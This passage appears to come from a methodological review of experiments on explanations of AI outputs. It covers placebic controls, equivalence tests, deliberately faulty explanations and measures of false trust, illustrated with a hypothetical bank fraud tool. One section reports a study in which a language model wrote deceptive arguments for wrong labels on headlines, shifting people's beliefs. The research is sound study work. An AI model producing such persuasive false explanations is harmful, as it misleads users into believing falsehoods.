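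The study describes these results without testing them statistically, which is appropriate for groups of ten. A difference of four against none would arise by chance about 9% of the time if explanations had no effect. The tie between placebic and real explanations is even less informative, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends roughly 40 percentage points in either direction. Six people strongly agreed with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" after real explanations, against three after placebic ones, so the two may still differ in their effect. All 30 participants had a background in information technology, and other users might have reacted differently. The results justify a larger study, but they can't establish that empty explanations work as well as real ones.

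The placebic text was also not quite empty. Participants read that "you will reach the best result with the recommendation," on the grounds that the algorithm had calculated it. This promise was relevant to the choice because the mother was willing to eat salad if it made enough difference. The group without explanations apparently never saw the promise. All four people in the placebic group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for her, so they may have been responding to the promise rather than to the presence of an explanation.

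### Two experiments on learning from explanations

Researchers at the University of Tulsa compared the same three conditions in two larger experiments, in which an AI agent taught people a skill. They called their informative explanations "actionable" because a learner could use them on later problems.

In the chess experiment, Shymanski and colleagues recruited people online to solve up to ten practice puzzles and then five test puzzles without help. The puzzles involved forks, which attack two pieces at once, and pins, which stop a piece from moving because it shields a more valuable one. During practice, the agent recommended a move after each mistake. One placebic explanation was "This move is the most advantageous," which participants already knew from the recommendation. The actionable explanation for the same puzzle was "This forks the king and rook with your pawn."

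The second experiment, from *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), divided 189 participants into three equal groups. They chose the age at which imaginary people should start claiming US Social Security, the public pension, to receive the most money over their lifetimes. After each of ten practice scenarios, everyone saw the best answer. The placebic group also read sentences such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." The actionable group learned that a person with a long lifespan should file later, because waiting increases the monthly payment. All three groups then completed ten test scenarios without explanations.

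| Average result | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess practice score (higher is better) | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Chess test score (higher is better) | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Social Security practice error, in years | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Social Security test error, in years | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

Actionable explanations led to significantly better test results than placebic ones in both experiments (p = .024 in chess and p = .0025 in the pension task), which is good evidence that an explanation's content matters for learning. The chess score combines speed and accuracy. Finding the two correct moves in 30 seconds gives a score of 0.129, and finding them in 48 seconds gives 0.102.

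The advantage of actionable explanations over no explanation was less certain. It was not significant in chess, and in the pension task it was significant for participants' bonus payments (p = .036) but not for the size of their errors (p = .073). The pension errors show why a study needs all three groups. Actionable explanations reduced the average error by 0.53 years compared with placebic ones, but by only 0.35 years compared with none, because the placebic group did slightly worse than the group without explanations. That 0.18-year difference may be due to chance or to reading time. Some placebic texts were longer than the actionable ones (33 words against 19 in one example), and participants had only seven and a half minutes for ten scenarios.

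The chess result is also weaker because the researchers discarded 163 of the 371 attempts at test puzzles, including all those that participants did not finish. Poor teaching may have caused some participants not to finish, so discarding their attempts could have changed the comparison between groups.

In chess, however, satisfaction ratings did not differ significantly between any of the groups, although the authors had expected people to be more satisfied with almost any explanation than with none. They suspect that people were annoyed because the rest of the screen blurred whenever an explanation appeared. This could have lowered satisfaction in both groups with explanations, but it affected them equally, so the comparison between placebic and actionable explanations is still fair.

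Placebic explanations did not significantly raise satisfaction in the pension task either. However, the group without explanations had no agent to rate, so the only satisfaction ratings available for every group were of the practice section. Those ratings used three statements, mostly about how well practice had prepared people for the test. Across all groups, people who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice section (r = −0.39), so the ratings may partly reflect how well people thought they had done.

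### Why a non-significant difference is not equivalence

Contrary to what Shymanski and colleagues concluded, the chess ratings do not support the hypothesis that placebic and actionable explanations satisfy users equally. A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one. With 32 and 35 people in the two groups, the 95% confidence interval extends about half a standard deviation on each side of the observed difference.

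To show that two conditions are nearly the same, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose a bound, Δ, which is the smallest difference that would matter in practice. If d is the observed difference and SE its standard error, the usual procedure calculates two statistics:

t₁ = (d + Δ) / SE

t₂ = (d − Δ) / SE

A large positive t₁ is evidence that the true difference is above −Δ, and a large negative t₂ is evidence that it is below +Δ. The conditions count as equivalent if both one-sided tests are significant. At the 5% level, both are significant exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −Δ and +Δ.

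Suppose the bank compares real and placebic reasons using trust ratings on a seven-point scale. The ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, and the bank decides that differences below 0.5 points don't matter. The observed difference is 0.1 points in both studies below.

| People per group | 90% confidence interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 0.5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −0.42 to +0.62 | No | No |
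| 150 | −0.13 to +0.33 | No | Yes |

The smaller study is inconclusive. The bank would need about 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence when the true difference is zero. Halving the equivalence bound would roughly quadruple that number.

The pension experiment did use equivalence tests, with a bound of 0.5 points on seven-point scales. Satisfaction with the agent was narrowly equivalent for placebic and actionable explanations (p = .048), with a 90% confidence interval, implied by Shymanski and colleagues' figures, of about −0.39 to +0.49. The results for satisfaction with the practice section and the perceived power of the explanations were inconclusive, being neither significantly different nor equivalent. Since only one of the three tests showed equivalence, the experiment offers modest support for the claim that users can't tell the two kinds of explanation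 apart.

The choice of equivalence bound matters just as much. Test errors with placebic explanations and with no explanations were equivalent within half a year, but actionable explanations reduced errors by only 0.35 years compared with no explanations. A test with this bound could therefore find two conditions equivalent even if they differed by as much as the researchers hoped to find. They should have chosen a smaller bound, which would have required more participants.

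Heino and colleagues' own trial is a clearer example of a useful null result. They sent 280 Finnish students daily text messages asking them to wear an activity monitor, and half got messages that began with a reason, such as the value of their participation. The reasons made no detectable difference to how long students wore the monitor, and the equivalence test ruled out effects larger than about 0.3 standard deviations. The students had already agreed to wear the device and may not have read every message, so the result doesn't rule out larger effects in other settings.

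### Where empty explanations help, and where they don't

Ooge, Kato and Verbert, in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, tested 37 teenagers on a website that recommended mathematics exercises. The placebic explanation was that the website's algorithm had calculated the recommendation. Teenagers who saw real explanations had higher trust scores, which combined several qualities such as competence and integrity, than those who saw placebic explanations or none. The placebic and no-explanation groups did not differ significantly, but with 12 or 13 people per group, this is weak evidence that placebic explanations have no effect on trust.

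Pupils who saw no explanations accepted fewer recommendations than pupils who saw placebic explanations (p = .039, one-sided), even though the two groups reported similar trust. A study that measured only trust would have missed this possible effect of explanation presence. The comments also showed that pupils read the same sentence differently. One complained that the website "just says calculated by the algorithm," while another, who had evidently read the explanation and found it sufficient, wrote that the algorithm recommended the exercise "thus I trust the algorithm."

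Some people may prefer to see no explanation. In *The Drawback of Insight* (Pias, Akter and colleagues, 2024), about 225 people rated how much they agreed with an AI system's labels for blurred photographs. One placebic (empty) explanation was "This is a trophy because it looks like a trophy," while a meaningful one mentioned the gold cup and white base. Participants who scored high on neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions, agreed more with labels that had no explanation, as did those who were less comfortable with technology.

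The placebic sentence put such users off about as much as the meaningful one, so the presence of text seems to have mattered more than its detail. The authors suggest instead that too much information may overwhelm these users. Without the placebic group, the amount of information would have looked like the obvious cause. The study also doesn't show that these users made worse judgments when they disagreed with the labels, since one label in five was wrong.

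The *Beyond Satisfaction* paper cites this study as evidence that placebic explanations strongly increase agreement, which is nearly the reverse of the study's main finding. This error is a reason for caution about the paper's other summaries, but two of them suggest an important limit. They describe studies in which placebic explanations increased trust or reduced perceived bias when people thought a human had made the decision, but not when they thought a machine had. The copying-machine experiment also involved requests between people, so its result may not carry over to software.

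Two other studies used poor explanations that were not placebic. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to guess whether songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest, then showed them an AI system's predictions. Half the participants also read plausible reasons that had nothing to do with how the system made its predictions. Seven of the 40 people given these reasons switched to the AI's answer at least once, compared with ten of the 40 without them. Those given reasons reported slightly higher trust. Neither difference was statistically significant, and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire. Invented reasons about a song's lyrics also give users something to think about, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of an explanation's presence.

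In *Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva et al., 2023), 300 people rated health claims before and after seeing an AI system's verdict. Some saw only the verdict, while others also got a plausible explanation or an implausible one, which could be irrelevant or vague, or could support the opposite conclusion. The verdict alone moved more than half of people's ratings towards the AI's answer, and getting a verdict often mattered more than which kind of explanation came with it. Every group in a study of explanations should therefore see the same outputs. If the bank showed flags only to reviewers who also got reasons, it would mainly measure the effect of the flags.

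### Writing a placebic control

A placebic explanation should match the real one in everything except the information it gives. Suppose the bank's real explanation is "The receiving account is one day old, and this customer has never sent more than €300." A suitable control, also 16 words long, would be "The tool flagged this transfer because it examined the transfer and classified it as likely fraud."

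1. List what reviewers without explanations will already know, including the flag, any certainty score, the details of the transfer and the instructions.
2. Write the placebic text using only facts on that list. Don't single out one detail of the transfer, because "The tool flagged this transfer of €4,000" suggests that the amount mattered.
3. Match each text to a real explanation in length, reading difficulty, position and colour. If the real explanation appears after two seconds or requires a click, the placebic one should too.
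4. Write several versions, so that reviewers don't see an identical sentence forty times, and assign them to flags at random. If a person chose the version for each flag, more confident wording might end up beside the correct ones.
5. Mix the placebic texts with real explanations and give them to independent judges who can see everything on the reviewers' screen. For each text, ask whether it looks like an explanation and what new fact it contains. Rewrite any placebic text in which a judge finds one.
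6. Ask a small pilot group to pick out the wrong flags, with half of them seeing placebic texts and half seeing none. If the texts help, they contain information that the judges missed.

The pilot in the last step can reveal only a large leak, because showing that two groups perform equally well takes many more people. The main study should therefore repeat the comparison. It should also record reading time and ask participants afterwards whether the explanations told them anything new and whether they found them annoying.

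Shymanski and colleagues mainly used empty explanations that restated known facts, and they note that tautologies or off-topic remarks might have different effects. They exclude random, misleading and false explanations as baselines because these do more than withhold information. A study with enough participants could use both restatements and tautologies. If the two gave different results, the measured effect of content would depend on which kind of empty text was used for comparison.

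### How a placebic control can fail

A faulty control can distort the results even if the real explanations stay the same. In the three hypothetical studies below, average trust is 4.0 without explanations and 4.6 with real ones.

| Placebic text | Trust with placebic text | Apparent effect of presence | Apparent effect of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Leaks useful information | 4.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
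| Irritates users | 3.7 | −0.3 | +0.9 |

If real content leaks into the empty explanations, the control group sees some of it, and content then looks unimportant. The nutrition app's promise of "the best result" may have had this effect. Certainty scores can have the opposite effect if only the group with real explanations sees them. In the same experiment, the four people who chose the salad after real explanations said they did so because the system was highly certain. The bank should therefore show its tool's certainty to every group or to none.

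When placebic explanations irritate users, they can lower trust below what it would be with no explanation, so comparing real explanations with them overstates the value of the content. In the e-learning experiment, the placebic group gave the website the lowest median ratings for competence and integrity. Ooge and colleagues therefore advise against using placebic text in a working product, as Eiband and colleagues had suggested doing until a system has enough data for a real explanation. They still recommend placebic text as a baseline in experiments. Including a group without explanations would reveal the irritation, because the placebic group would report less trust than that group. In a study with only real and placebic explanations, the same result would look like a large benefit of explaining well.

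## Varying explanation quality on purpose

A placebic control can show whether an explanation's content matters, but it can't show the effect of a wrong or misleading explanation, because it gives no information that could mislead anyone. To measure that effect, researchers can show all participants the same outputs, give some participants good explanations and others bad ones, and check that the two sets of explanations differ as intended.

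Suppose the bank shows every reviewer the same 100 flags, with good reasons for one group, bad reasons for a second and none for a third. Average trust is 4.8 points with good reasons, 3.2 with bad ones and 4.0 with none, so good reasons raise trust by 0.8 points and bad ones lower it by 0.8. These two effects cancelled out in laboratory B. Here the researchers can measure them separately because they set q, the share of good explanations, to 1 in the first group and 0 in the second.

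In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), people looked for faults with the help of an AI system. Explanations made no significant difference to overall performance (p = .681), but their effect depended strongly on whether the AI's output and explanation were correct (p < .001). In some of the incorrect cases, the AI's output itself was wrong, such as when it missed a fault, so explanation quality may not account for all of the difference.

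Researchers should also pair good and bad explanations equally often with right and wrong outputs. If most bad explanations accompanied wrong flags, reviewers could treat a bad explanation as a sign that the flag was wrong. In *Can You Explain That?* (2019), people played an image-retrieval game using an AI's answers to questions about pictures. Players did worse with incorrect explanations, and generally no better with correct ones than with none. But when most of the AI's answers were wrong, a few correct explanations helped, apparently because players could pick out the answers worth using.

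### What "bad" can mean

An explanation can be bad in at least four ways, and a study has to specify which of them it varies.

| Fault | Example beside a fraud flag | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | "The transfer was made at 3 a.m.", when the tool used only the account's age | Change the time and see whether the flag disappears |
| False about the world | "The receiving account is one day old", when it is ten years old | Compare it with the bank's records |
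| Irrelevant | "The amount is an even number" | Ask people who know about fraud |
| Mismatched to the output | "The customer has paid this account every month for six years" | Ask judges which decision the reason supports |

These faults can occur separately. If the tool did react to even amounts, the third reason would be true and faithful but still irrelevant to fraud. Some faults are easier to notice than others. A reviewer would probably see that six years of regular payments don't support a fraud flag, but could not tell that the tool hadn't used the time of day.

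*Don’t Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein et al., 2025) uses three criteria from earlier work. An explanation is coherent if it fits the system's output, factually correct if it is true of the subject, and pertinent if it refers to features that are in the input. An explanation could meet all three criteria and still be unfaithful, meaning that it misreports what produced the output.

### Building and checking explanations of cats and dogs

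*The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) is a good model for making explanations of different quality. In the study, 60 students judged the accuracy of a simulated system that sorted pictures into cats and dogs.

1. They chose 40 pictures and gave each a label, so that the system was right about either 95% or 70% of them.
2. They drew two versions of each explanation by hand, using red boxes. Strong explanations marked features such as the eyes, ears, snout and paws. Weak ones marked mostly background or nondescript patches of fur.
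3. In pilot tests, 14 people rated how well the marked areas distinguished the animal, on a five-point scale. A rating matched the design if it was positive for a strong explanation or negative for a weak one. Neutral ratings counted as failures.
4. They dropped or redrew any explanation with less than an 80% match, and tested the new versions. If ten people rated a weak explanation and seven were negative, two neutral and one positive, it would fail with a 70% match.
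5. They assigned each student to one level of accuracy and to strong, weak or no explanations, balancing the groups for familiarity with machine learning.

After reviewing the 40 pictures, the students saw 50 new ones without labels or explanations and predicted whether the system would classify each correctly. They then estimated its accuracy as a percentage.

Weak explanations made the system seem less accurate than it had been. Explanation type accounted for 28.5% of the variation in how far students' predictions differed from the accuracy they had observed (F(2,54) = 12.29, p < .001). Predictions were significantly lower with weak explanations than with strong ones (p < .01) or none (p < .001). Explanation type accounted for 13% of the variation in direct estimates of accuracy, where only the difference between weak explanations and none was significant (p < .05). Strong explanations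 did not make the system seem more accurate than no explanations did, but with about 20 people per type, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. A study that only compared having explanations with having none would have found a harmful effect if its explanations were weak and no effect if they were strong.

Nourani and colleagues point out that "strong" means sensible to people, not faithful to the model. A real classifier might well identify a dog by the grass behind it, and a weak explanation would then be the faithful one. The students' low predictions may also have been more reasonable than "underestimated" suggests. Someone who learns that a classifier relies on the grass has reason to expect mistakes on new pictures, even if it has done well so far. This would fit the smaller effect on direct estimates, which were not about new pictures.

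The students also rated every explanation during the review, which gave the researchers a second manipulation check. They rated strong explanations much higher than weak ones (F(1,35) = 35.37, p < .001), and explanation type accounted for about half of the variation in ratings. However, judging 40 explanations in a row may have made the students more attentive to faults than people normally are. Having other people rate the explanations avoids this problem.

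### Swapped explanations in cooking videos

Members of the same group then tested a working system in *Don’t Explain without Verifying Veracity* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2020). They recruited 160 people online to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about cooking videos, such as whether somebody cut an orange on a plate. One group worked without AI. The other three groups saw the same AI answers, 16 of which were right, with accurate explanations, inaccurate explanations or none. An explanation marked the relevant parts of the video and listed the actions, objects and locations that the system had detected. For the inaccurate explanations, the researchers used ones the system had produced for other questions and checked that none was helpful by accident.

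People made fewer errors with accurate explanations than with the AI's answers alone (p < .05). Those given inaccurate explanations made more errors than people who saw only the answers (p < .001) and more than people who had no AI (p < .05). Participants without explanations agreed with the system about 80% of the time. Agreement was significantly higher with accurate explanations and significantly lower with inaccurate ones.

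Nourani and colleagues conclude that inaccurate explanations made people mistrust the system and reject its correct answers. But the explanations may instead have directed people to the wrong part of the video. Someone looking for an orange might jump to the marked part, see only a carrot, and answer no without thinking about the system's reliability. People with inaccurate explanations also worked faster than those with none, which is consistent with either account. A record of which parts people watched would help distinguish the two.

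Perceived accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could track how often the system was right. If the researchers had recorded only perceived accuracy, they would have missed the effect on people's decisions.

The inaccurate explanations were also harder to spot than the weak ones in the cat-and-dog experiment. People rated them only slightly less helpful than accurate ones (F(1,76) = 4.18, p < .05), and accuracy accounted for about 5% of the variation in ratings.

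### A conclusion that the results contradict

In *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022) asked 167 people to predict students' final grades from facts such as absences and their parents' jobs. Participants made a prediction, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. The researchers measured trust by the size of this change, which they call the response shift.

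They trained a good AI and a poor one, and used LIME to explain the predictions of both. An explanation was "good" if it came from the AI that had made the prediction and "poor" if it came from the other AI. Participants did 30 practice trials with feedback, which let them learn how accurate their AI was, and then 30 test trials.

In the paper's results, people working with the good AI changed their predictions significantly more without an explanation than with a good one (p < .05), and no other difference between the explanation conditions was significant. This contradicts the paper's discussion section, which states that explanations of either quality increased the response shift with the good AI. The study is therefore not evidence that the mere presence of an explanation makes people accept advice. The results do support the paper's other conclusion, that users of the poor AI were more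 sensitive to explanation quality. Their predictions shifted much less with poor explanations than with good ones or none (p < .0001).

With the good AI, people who saw good explanations changed their predictions less than people who saw none but ended up with more accurate ones, so a larger change was not always better.

Even the correctly reported results are uncertain, for three reasons.

- Shafti and colleagues report no manipulation check. The two AIs had the same design and training data and differed only in how fast they learned, so their explanations may have cited many of the same features. A "poor" explanation of the poor AI actually came from the better model and may have looked more sensible.
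- Some participants in the groups without explanations had seen good ones during practice.
- The analysis averaged the shifts of everyone in a group for each student profile, and then compared the groups across profiles. If one group happened to include more people who readily change their minds, it would show larger shifts on every profile. The very small p-value may partly reflect such differences between people, since there were only about 14 participants in each of the 12 versions of the experiment.

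### Wrong reasons for right answers

Spitzer and colleagues studied whether people learn bad reasoning from a system that gives correct answers. They asked 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants worked without AI, with the AI's answers alone, or with its answers plus either correct or incorrect explanations. The answers were always right, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations. The incorrect explanations described a different style from the answer but referred to features visible in the picture. By the researchers' criteria, they were incoherent and factually incorrect but pertinent. Afterwards, everyone classified six more buildings without help.

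| Group (40 people each) | Accuracy during the task | Accuracy afterwards, without AI | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI answers only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Incorrect explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

During the task, people were significantly less accurate with incorrect explanations than with correct ones (p = .021), though the difference was less than one building in twelve. They were not significantly less accurate with incorrect explanations than with answers alone.

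The evidence for lasting harm is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. On the later test, people given correct explanations and people given incorrect ones did not differ significantly (p = .085), and Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that this does not support their hypothesis. People given incorrect explanations described the styles worse than people given only answers (p = .046 after correction for multiple tests), but not significantly worse than people given correct explanations (p = .104).

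The paper also concludes that explanations increase trust whether or not they are correct. Average trust scores were 48.8% with correct explanations, 47.1% with incorrect ones and 44.7% with answers alone. The paper reports no significance test for these small differences. The group without AI scored 46.3%, higher than the group with answers alone, so the scores may partly reflect general attitudes to AI.

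Because the AI was always right, the experiment can't show whether a bad explanation would help people catch a wrong answer. Anyone who ignored the explanations and copied every answer would have scored 100%.

Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024) also paired correct advice on logic puzzles with misleading explanations. They found that the explanations influenced participants, and called this the "XAI halo effect". *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment that suggests how this might happen. When the AI's decision was right but its explanation was flawed, most people tried to reconcile the two rather than immediately doubt the decision. They were more likely to question the decision when a visual explanation and a written one conflicted.

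### Faulty heat maps on photographs of faces

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, ran a much larger experiment, with 1,058 participants in 13 groups. People guessed the ages of strangers from photographs, usually after seeing an AI's prediction. Some also saw one of three kinds of heat map. The strong maps, which came from the model that made the predictions, focused on details of the face. The "spurious" maps came from a model trained on photographs whose backgrounds had been altered to match the person's age, and these maps often highlighted the background as well as the face. The random maps highlighted an area near the edge, whatever the picture showed.

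Guesses made without AI were off by 10.0 years on average. The AI's prediction alone reduced the error to 8.4 years. With heat maps, the average error was 8.0 years for strong maps, 8.5 for spurious maps and 8.7 for random maps, but these differences were not significant. Introducing the AI as a fallible teammate called Pat, without any explanation, worked as well as the strong maps.

Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close participants' guesses were to the AI's predictions, and again found no significant differences. Participants also gave the explanations similar ratings for being easy to understand and reasonable, with the strong maps scoring 5.37 out of 7, the spurious ones 5.05 and the random ones 4.71. One participant noticed that the AI had done badly at recognising faces but still followed it because the ages seemed mostly right.

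These results leave open whether explanation quality affects trust. Compared with showing the prediction alone, random maps could have moved guesses up to 1.48 years further from the AI's prediction, and strong maps could have moved them up to 1.08 years closer. Effects of this size would be 30–40% of the usual distance, according to the paper. The average errors are also in the order one would expect if quality mattered a little.

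### Arguments for false labels

A language model can write a fluent argument for either side of a question. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such arguments on 589 people. Participants rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received an AI's verdict, and could then revise their rating. Some saw only a label, "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation. Some verdicts were deliberately wrong.

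The researchers had GPT-3, an older language model, complete sentences such as "This is false because…" for each headline. They generated several versions, ranked them automatically, and checked the best ones for truth and logic. The final set had one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines. The two kinds did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so these features are unlikely to account for a difference in persuasiveness.

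A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points (p = .009) and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72 (p = .0001). Because this comparison keeps the output fixed, it is good evidence that deceptive explanations add to the effect of a wrong label, although the labels accounted for more of the change.

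The finding in the paper's title, that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones, is less secure because the two kinds of explanation also came with opposite labels. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but can move down by three after a deceptive one. The difference may therefore partly reflect how far ratings could move in each direction.

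When the explanation of a false headline was logically invalid, belief in the headline was 0.35 points lower than with a valid explanation (p = .02). An explanation was invalid if its conclusion would not follow even if its claims were true. The difference for true headlines was not significant. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no less susceptible to deceptive explanations, which made them somewhat more likely to believe false headlines.

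### When users notice a bad explanation

| Experiment | Bad explanations | Did people notice? | Effect compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nourani and colleagues, cats and dogs | Boxes on background or nondescript fur | Yes, clearly | Lower perceived accuracy |
| Nourani and colleagues, cooking videos | Explanations of other questions | Slightly | More errors and less agreement |
| Shafti and colleagues, school grades | Explanations of another model | No ratings reported | Smaller shifts with the poor AI, no significant change with the good one |
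| Spitzer and colleagues, buildings | Descriptions of a different style | No ratings reported | No significant change in accuracy |
| Chu and colleagues, ages | Heat maps of the wrong area | Slightly | No significant change in error or trust |
| Danry and colleagues, headlines | Arguments for a wrong label | Partly, when the logic was faulty | More belief in the wrong label |

These experiments used different tasks and measures, so comparing them can suggest reasons for the pattern but can't confirm any. One possible reason is that people notice faults they can judge with ordinary knowledge. Most people know that a dog is easier to identify from its face than from the grass around it, but few know which features distinguish Art Deco. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes a similar result from a bird identification experiment, in which incorrect explanations reduced accuracy,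 particularly among non-experts.

However, people don't always rate an explanation poorly when its fault is visible. The random heat maps missed the face entirely, and people still gave them 4.71 out of 7. Nourani and colleagues had participants judge each explanation as they went along in both experiments, while Chu and colleagues asked only at the end. People may notice a fault mainly when they have a reason to look for it.

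Feedback probably matters too. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments on repeated conversations with an AI adviser. People adjusted to the quality of its advice only when they learned the right answers. Without this feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. The experiments varied the advice, not the explanations, but users who can't recognise bad advice will probably struggle to spot a bad explanation for it.

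The bank could test these ideas by giving some reviewers explanations with an obvious fault, such as a mismatch with the flag, and others explanations with a fault that only testing the tool could reveal. Half of each group would learn after every decision whether the transfer had been fraudulent. If this feedback helped only with the obvious faults, telling reviewers the outcomes would not protect them from unfaithful explanations.

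### Hand-made explanations and real ones

A critic could object that no real system produces explanations this bad. Nourani and colleagues selected pictures on which raters clearly agreed, and Spitzer and colleagues gave one group a wrong explanation for every building. Real faults are often less clear-cut. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes explanations that list every available feature although most had no influence, and others that change when the data and model stay the same.

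The objection is right that an experiment with extreme examples can't show how much a particular product's faults affect users, though it can show that quality affects them. Hand-made explanations also let researchers change one property at a time. When a real system gets explanations wrong, the inputs may be unusually difficult, and users might be reacting to that difficulty. Explanations that aren't artificial can also have harmful effects. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that common types of language-model explanation made people more willing to accept answers, whether or not the answers were correct.

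Researchers can make their materials more realistic in several ways:

- Swap real explanations between inputs, as in the video experiment. The wording and layout stay authentic, although the mismatch may be more obvious than the system's usual faults.
- Use two real explanation methods that differ in measured faithfulness, and present both in the same format.
- Copy faults that testing has found in the system, at the rate at which they occur.
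- Vary quality in steps. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, earlier research had not established how people's understanding changes as correctness rises or falls by degrees.

The last approach would also test the averaging formula. Suppose trust is 4.8 when all of the tool's reasons are good and 3.2 when all are bad. If good and bad reasons average out, reviewers who see an even mixture should rate their trust at about 4.0. If they rate it at 3.4, bad reasons must affect trust more than good ones do, and the bank would gain more from removing its worst reasons than the formula predicts.

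### The ethics of misleading participants

These experiments can leave people with false beliefs. A false belief about Art Deco does little harm, but one about a news story or medical claim might do more. Danry and colleagues told participants at the end that some of the AI's feedback had been "simply deceptive", but the message they quote does not identify which feedback was false. Spitzer and colleagues cite psychological research in which misinformation continued to affect people's thinking after a correction, so a general warning may not be enough.

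A debriefing should therefore list every false explanation the participant saw, with the correct information beside it. Researchers can then ask for the ratings again to check whether the false beliefs are gone. The bank should also run its experiment on past transfers whose outcomes it knows, because a bad reason beside a live transfer could cost a customer money.

Warning participants in advance that some explanations are false works against the purpose of the study, because they will look for faults and the experiment will then underestimate how often people miss them. One compromise is to tell every group that the system and its explanations can be wrong, which is true of any real product, without saying who will see the altered explanations. An ethics committee can judge whether the remaining deception is justified, and participants should be able to withdraw their data once they learn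 about it.

Danry and colleagues acknowledge that publishing their findings could help someone write more convincing misinformation, but argue that people need to understand the danger early enough to prepare for it. That argument is stronger for publishing general findings, such as the effect of faulty logic, than for publishing a collection of the most persuasive false explanations. Other researchers need the materials to check the work, so sharing them on request is reasonable.

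## Measuring what users understand and when they rely on the system

Good and bad explanations can lead users to agree with a system about equally often but make very different decisions. A study therefore has to measure separately how often users accept correct and incorrect outputs.

### Splitting agreement by whether the system was right

Suppose the bank's reviewers judge 100 flags, of which 80 are right. With good explanations, they accept 90% of the right flags and 40% of the wrong ones. With bad explanations, they accept 85% of the right flags and 70% of the wrong ones.

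| | Good explanations | Bad explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags accepted | 72 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Wrong flags accepted | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| All flags accepted | 80 | 82 |
| Correct decisions | 72 + 12 = 84 | 68 + 6 = 74 |
| False-trust rate | 8 of 80 (10%) | 14 of 82 (17%) |

The bad explanations led to ten fewer correct decisions, which left reviewers below the 80 they would have made by accepting every flag. A researcher who recorded only overall agreement would see a difference of two flags, and might even conclude that the bad explanations worked slightly better.

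The false-trust rate in the last row is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong:

false-trust rate = wrong outputs accepted / all outputs accepted

In this example, the false-trust rate is the share of blocked transfers that were legitimate. The rate depends on the system's accuracy as well as on its users. If only half the flags were right and reviewers accepted the same percentages of right and wrong flags, the false-trust rates would be 31% and 45%. Researchers therefore can't compare rates between studies whose systems differed in accuracy. A low rate can also hide excessive caution. A reviewer who accepted one obvious fraud and released everything else would have a false-trust rate of zero, but 79 customers would lose money. Reporting the acceptance rates for right and wrong flags alongside the false-trust rate avoids both problems.

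When a question has more than two possible answers, a user can reject the system's wrong answer and still choose another wrong one. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an error as corrected only if the participant chose the right answer. In one of its experiments, 80 people answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right 60% of the time.

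| What participants saw (20 people each) | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations helped in both respects, and the gain in accuracy was significant. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and for corrected errors, so one is probably a copying mistake. In a similar experiment with visual puzzles, no kind of explanation helped the 100 participants significantly more than the AI's answer alone. Those who read a language model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of its errors.

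Cohen and colleagues conclude that the best kind of support depends on the task. That is plausible, since a reader can check a verbal argument against the text of a logic question more easily than they can check a description of a visual pattern. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the explanations for the puzzles, while the newer ChatGPT-5 wrote those for the logic questions. Better explanations could therefore account for part of the difference, and nobody can tell how much without a separate measure of explanation goodness.

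### False trust in language models' answers

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* compared several kinds of text that people see beside a language model's answer. The model answered problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged whether each of eight answers was right and earned 25 cents per correct judgment. Four of the eight answers were right.

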